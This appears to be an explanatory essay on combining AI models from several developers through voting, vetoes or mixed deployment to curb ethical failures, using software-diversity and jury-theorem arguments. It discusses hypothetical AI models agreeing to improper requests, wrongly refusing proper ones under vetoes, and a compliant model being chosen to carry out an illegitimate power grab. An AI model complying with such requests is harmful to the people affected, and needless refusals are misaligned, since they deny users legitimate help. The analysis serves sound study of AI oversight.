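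Models from different developers can make highly correlated errors. Zhang recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks. In calm markets, 97% of their joint calls were unanimous recommendations to buy. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if they had erred independently. This is an extreme case, because three models that nearly always recommend buying will usually all be wrong when a stock falls.

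A common way to summarise such correlation is the effective number of independent votes,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many models the panel had, the number could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

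The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, including giving more weight to accurate models, but reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved. The models may look less alike on clearer questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and chose many questions on which those people had disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable answers.

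### Giving every model a veto

If any model can block an action, an improper action goes ahead only when every model approves it. The table compares this rule with voting for the same three models.

| How the models' failures overlap | One model | Majority of three | Veto by any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| A tenth common to all | 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Half common to all | 10 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
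| All shared by exactly two models | 10 | 15 | 0 |

*Improper requests carried out, per 1,000 received*

A veto is always at least as safe as a vote. It is only slightly safer when the main problem is a failing that all the models share, but much safer when two models tend to share a failing that the third lacks.

The cost is that wrongful refusals add up. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of proper requests, and the three do so independently, they block

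1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

of proper requests between them. With five models, the figure is 9.6%. Here correlation helps, because models that refuse the same things block fewer requests in total. If half of each model's wrongful refusals are common to all three, they block about 4%.

Proper requests are presumably much more common than improper ones, so vetoes can add many wrongful refusals. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are improper, and that half of each kind of error is common to all the models. A single model would carry out 10 improper requests and refuse about 20,000 proper ones. Three models, each with a veto, would carry out 5 improper requests and refuse about 40,000 proper ones. That is about 4,000 extra refusals for each improper act prevented.

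Engineers accept this trade-off when stopping is safe, as when a disagreement between two programs turns railway signals red. Bishop calculates that a pair of programs that stops whenever they disagree can carry as little as a third of the risk of three programs that vote. But a refusal by an AI model can do harm. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because it may deny somebody important information or support. It also says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. A veto makes sense for those tasks and for actions that nobody can undo. For routine bookkeeping, 4,000 refusals is probably too many.

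Each model may also become less careful when others are checking. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, since it can rely on other safeguards. That is sensible advice for avoiding needless refusals, but if every model on a panel followed it, each would fail more often than it does alone.

### Serving different people with different models

When nobody votes and each client uses one of several models, mixing doesn't reduce the average number of failures. If every model fails 1 time in 100, so does the mixture. Mixing only changes how many people a particular failing affects at once.

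To calculate this, suppose that a model either always agrees to a particular kind of improper request or never does, and that it agrees to a fraction *p* of all the kinds. Real models are less consistent, but this captures the worry that a model's decisions work like policies. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the models' shares of users. For a randomly chosen kind of request, the share of users whose model agrees has an average of *p* and a variance of

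*p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)Σ*w*²],

where Σ*w*² is the sum of the squared shares. Each model contributes its own variance, *p*(1 − *p*), multiplied by its squared share. Each pair contributes a covariance, *ρp*(1 − *p*), multiplied by twice the product of their shares. The shares sum to 1, so the weights on the pairs sum to 1 − Σ*w*², and rearranging gives the formula.

With a single model, Σ*w*² is 1, so the bracket equals 1. With five equal shares, Σ*w*² is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If *ρ* is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the variance falls only to 60% of its single-model level.

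| Correlation between models | Two equal shares | Five | Twenty | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 28% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

*Variance compared with everybody using one model*

The variance can't fall below *ρ* times its original level, however many developers join. It falls less when the models have unequal shares of users. If five models have 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of users, and *ρ* is 0.5, the variance falls only to 71% of its original level.

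In the example, a single model would agree to 10 kinds of improper request in every 1,000, and each would affect everybody. With five equally popular models that share half their failures, 5 kinds would still affect everybody, and about 25 more would affect only some users, usually a fifth of them. Mixing models would therefore increase the number of kinds that go wrong for at least some users from 10 to about 30, but halve the number that go wrong for everyone.

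This is a real benefit if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, or if the same people would otherwise be harmed every time. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls the second problem *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. If one employer's model wrongly rejects someone, they can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer uses the same model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls this a bottleneck that can shut people out of many opportunities at once. Mixing developers helps, as it did in the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, but Bommasani found that merely sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike.

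Mixing models can do harm if a single failure would be catastrophic. If one model's help is enough for somebody to build a weapon, it doesn't matter that the other four refused. A determined client could ask each model in turn, and in the example the chance that at least one of the five agrees to an improper request is about 3%, compared with 1% for one model.

Being able to ask another model also helps people whom one model has wrongly refused. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so that they can seek help elsewhere, which is useful only if some other source behaves differently. When users can switch between separate models, the effect is the opposite of a veto, because both wrongful and rightful refusals become easier to get around.

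This formula uses the total correlation, whatever its cause. Jo and colleagues studied how much of that correlation comes from the difficulty of the cases, which matters for deciding whether a new developer could do better. But people whom several models have failed at once are no better off if the reason was that their case was hard.

### How a profession compares

A large profession such as accounting is like a mixture of thousands of models with tiny shares. Σ*w*² is then almost zero, so the variance depends almost entirely on how strongly the members' failures are correlated. Those failures won't be independent, because accountants study the same textbooks, follow the same standards and respond to similar incentives.

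People's errors seem to be less correlated than AI models'. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. By the formula, that implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But Kohli drew the human judgements from the same responses that defined the correct answers, which biases the comparison in people's favour. The task was also about the meaning of sentences, so it provides little evidence of how often accountants would give in to the same dishonest client.

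The difference matters most when wrongdoing requires many people to cooperate. Anthropic points out that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along with them, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" such a scheme requires, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. But if copies of one model do all the work, they effectively make one decision, no matter how many are running.

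Suppose that a scheme succeeds if more than half of those asked to carry it out comply, and that each has a 30% chance of complying. If one model does all the work, the scheme has a 30% chance of success. If thousands of people decide independently, it has almost none. Now suppose that half of that 30% comes from a cause that makes everyone comply, such as a convincing false justification. The scheme would then succeed 19% of the time with five models sharing the work equally, and 15% of the time with thousands of people. So models from five developers could provide most of the protection of a large profession whose members were just as correlated. A profession's advantage over the five models would come more from its members being less alike than from there being more of them.

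This assumes that the organisers can't choose who does the work. If they can test all five models and give everything to one that complies, their chance of success rises to 68%, more than twice their chance if only one model existed. Organisers can also pick compliant people, but finding thousands of them is much harder than finding one compliant model and running thousands of copies. For mixing to protect against abuse of power, somebody other than the would-be abuser has to choose the models.

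### When several answers are acceptable

Voting works best when there is one correct output. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that even ordinary calculations don't always have one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs may calculate 99.999 and 100.001 for the same quantity. If the next step depends on whether the quantity is above 100, the programs may do completely different things. A voter may then find no majority even though no version has failed.

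Ethical decisions often have several acceptable answers that differ by more than rounding. A manager might tell a struggling employee about a complaint today or wait until after a funeral, and either choice could be decent. If three models recommend three different acceptable courses, it would be a mistake to count their disagreement as a failure.

Voting separately on the parts of a decision can also produce a result that no model would accept. Suppose three models advise a charity that can afford to support only two of three projects. One chooses A and B, another B and C, and another A and C. Each project gets two votes out of three, so the charity would fund all three and overspend. Bishop describes the same difficulty with railway signals, where the whole set has to be consistent, so voting on each signal separately isn't enough.

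For ethical questions, it may be better for a company to have one model propose a plan and ask the others whether it breaks a stated rule, rather than ask them all which plan is best. All the acceptable plans should then pass, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that some model has made a mistake.

### When the majority is wrong

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for trusting majorities. His *jury theorem* applies when voters choose independently between a correct and an incorrect option, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as more voters join.

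The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that independence is unrealistic even when voters never communicate, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking. The votes may be independent once we know the common causes in a particular case, just as two programs' failures are independent in Eckhardt and Lee's theory once we know the input. But then voters will be worse than chance in some cases. A more realistic version of the theorem allows for this by requiring only that voters are more often better than chance by a given amount than worse than chance by the same amount. It concludes that even an enormous group will remain fallible.

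For example, suppose that 95% of cases are straightforward, and each model is right on 90% of them. The other 5% are misleading, and each model is right on only 10% of those.

| Number of models voting | Right on straightforward cases | Right on misleading cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% | 86.0% |
| Three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 92.5% |
| Nine | 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 95% |

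More votes improve the overall result but make the wrong answer nearly certain in the misleading cases. If most developers' models shared a moral blind spot, voting would have the same effect, removing the good answer that a single model might occasionally have given.

Votes can also be correlated because voters copy one another. In one version of the theorem, each voter forms an opinion but has some probability of adopting an "opinion leader's" view instead. If voters deciding alone are right with probability *p*, a very large group can outvote a mistaken leader only if the probability of copying is less than 1 − 1/(2*p*). For voters who are right 90% of the time, this threshold is about 44%. Developers who train their models on the outputs of one leading model could give it a similar role. Above the threshold, adding such models to a vote would not correct the leader's mistakes.

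Weak voters are a problem even when failures are uncorrelated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better. Suppose a model that fails 1% of the time is joined by two that each fail 10% of the time. If all three fail independently, their majority fails 1.2% of the time, which is worse than the first model alone. If the two added models each fail 5% of the time instead, the majority fails only 0.3% of the time.

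All these theorems assume that an answer can be correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't require moral truths independent of human beings. A standard that a society has already constructed is enough, as long as the vote itself doesn't determine what counts as right. A rule against backdating invoices clearly qualifies. On a contested moral question, a majority vote among models may show only which view is most common among them.

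### When the norms themselves are at fault

All teams in an N-version project work from the same specification. AI models from different developers don't have a single ethical specification, but laws, professional codes and widely shared moral beliefs serve much the same purpose. Several models may fill a gap in these standards in the same wrong way, or all faithfully follow a standard that is mistaken. Bishop warns that too much reliance on diverse software can produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", and a mixture of well-behaved models could similarly conform to a bad law.

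Correlation is welcome when it means that the models all do the right thing, so developers needn't avoid common norms just to keep their models different. A clear shared rule might halve each model's failure rate, from 10 in 1,000 to 5, without preventing the 1 failure in 1,000 that is common to all the models. The models would be more correlated, because a fifth of each one's failures would be common instead of a tenth. But a vote among three would fail about 1.0 time in 1,000 instead of 1.2, and people who used only one model would see half as many failures.

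Salako and Strigini found a similar trade-off when software teams share corrections to their specification. This trade-off suggests that AI developers should agree on the norms that nearly everyone accepts, but differ in how they train and test their models to follow them. One developer might then still notice a failing the others missed.

### The best case for mixing

The strongest reason to mix models is that nobody can be sure in advance which will turn out badly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue in *Design Diversity* that even a good development process can produce an unusually bad system, and that diversity reduces this risk, a benefit that may not show up in an average.

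Suppose each developer has a 1 in 20 chance of releasing a bad model, which fails 20% of the time, while a good model fails 1% of the time. Anyone who depends on a single developer has a 5% chance of getting a bad model. If three developers' models vote, the chance that two or more are bad is only 0.7%, provided the developers go wrong independently. If just one is bad and the models' failures are independent, the vote fails about 0.4% of the time, less often than a good model alone. If the two good models share half their failures, the vote still fails only about 0.7% of the time.

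Ron and colleagues saw this benefit with coding agents, where voting removed about 10,000 failures that only the worst program had. The same protection may be needed against ethical failings, because they vary widely between models and can appear or disappear with a new release. But a developer's own models also differ, so keeping an older model as a check on its successor could provide some of this protection at a lower cost.

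Whether mixing models is worthwhile depends on which risk matters most. Popov and colleagues distinguish the expected number of failures, the chance of any failure during a system's lifetime, and the chance that the system is less reliable than its users can tolerate. Giving different people different models leaves the expected number of failures unchanged, but makes it more likely that somebody suffers a failure and less likely that everybody depends on an intolerably unreliable model. An insurer might find that trade-off acceptable, while somebody guarding against the misuse of biology might not.

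Disagreement between models can also serve as a warning. In Kohli's main test, the models were right on 91% of the questions on which all nine agreed, but on only 63% of the rest. People could therefore concentrate on the cases where models disagree. This could catch many more failures than a vote if failures tend to affect two models out of three, because the third would disagree on 15 of every 1,000 improper requests, and the other two would outvote it each time. If most shared failures affect all three models, it would catch hardly any more than a vote.

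Disagreement is an imperfect sign of error, however. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate what would happen with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority would almost never be wrong, but at least two advisers would dissent in 61% of cases, so investigating every split would waste a lot of time. A narrow split is more informative. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

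Unanimous answers look the same whether they are right or wrong. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9% of the questions on which they all agreed, but would have been wrong on only about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and someone still needs to check a sample of the unanimous answers.

### The best case for one better model

If different models serve different people, the only way to reduce the average number of failures is to improve the models or move people to better ones. Cutting a single model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would halve both the average number of people harmed and the variance in the earlier formula. Splitting users equally among five models with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by only 40% and would not change the average.

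Improving a single model compares well with having several models vote. If all three models share half of their failures, a vote among them does no better than one model that fails half as often, and it requires running three models for every decision. It can also be hard to find two more models that are good enough to add.

Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that they differ in useful ways. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, distinguish diversity in how teams work, in the products they make, in the faults those products contain and in when the products fail. Only the last kind directly affects reliability, and the others may not produce it. In Kohli's test, the most similar pair of models was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

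Littlewood and colleagues offer a cautious way to estimate how much a second version reduces failures. If no particular fault is likely to be in more than a given fraction of versions, the rate at which two versions fail together should be at most that fraction of a single version's failure rate. So if the most common ethical failing were in half of all models, we could conclude only that a second model would at least halve the failures that get through. The rule also assumes that a fault in one version doesn't make the same fault more likely in another, which could easily be false if developers learn from one another's models.

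Improving one model also has limits, because its developer can fix only the failings it knows about. Another developer's model may be one of the best ways to find others. For software, Littlewood and colleagues found too little evidence to confirm or reject Hatton's view that diversity becomes more worthwhile as versions improve. Whether mixing helps more as AI models improve depends on whether training removes the failings they share or only those specific to each model.

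Even if one model were clearly the most accurate, it might not be best for everybody to use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them separately. For example, if two firms recruit from the same faulty ranking, the second firm never independently reassesses the good candidates the first overlooked. Decision quality can fall in this way without any unusual shock or dramatic failure.

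Bishop calculates that if each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, three versions are no more likely to have a fault-free majority than a single version is to be fault-free. If the chance is 90%, voting among three versions reduces the risk about threefold, and at 99% it does so about thirtyfold. The calculation assumes that versions have faults independently of one another, which is optimistic for AI models. But it suggests that mixing would work best as an extra precaution among models that are already good, and that a panel of mediocre models would be a poor substitute for one that behaves well.
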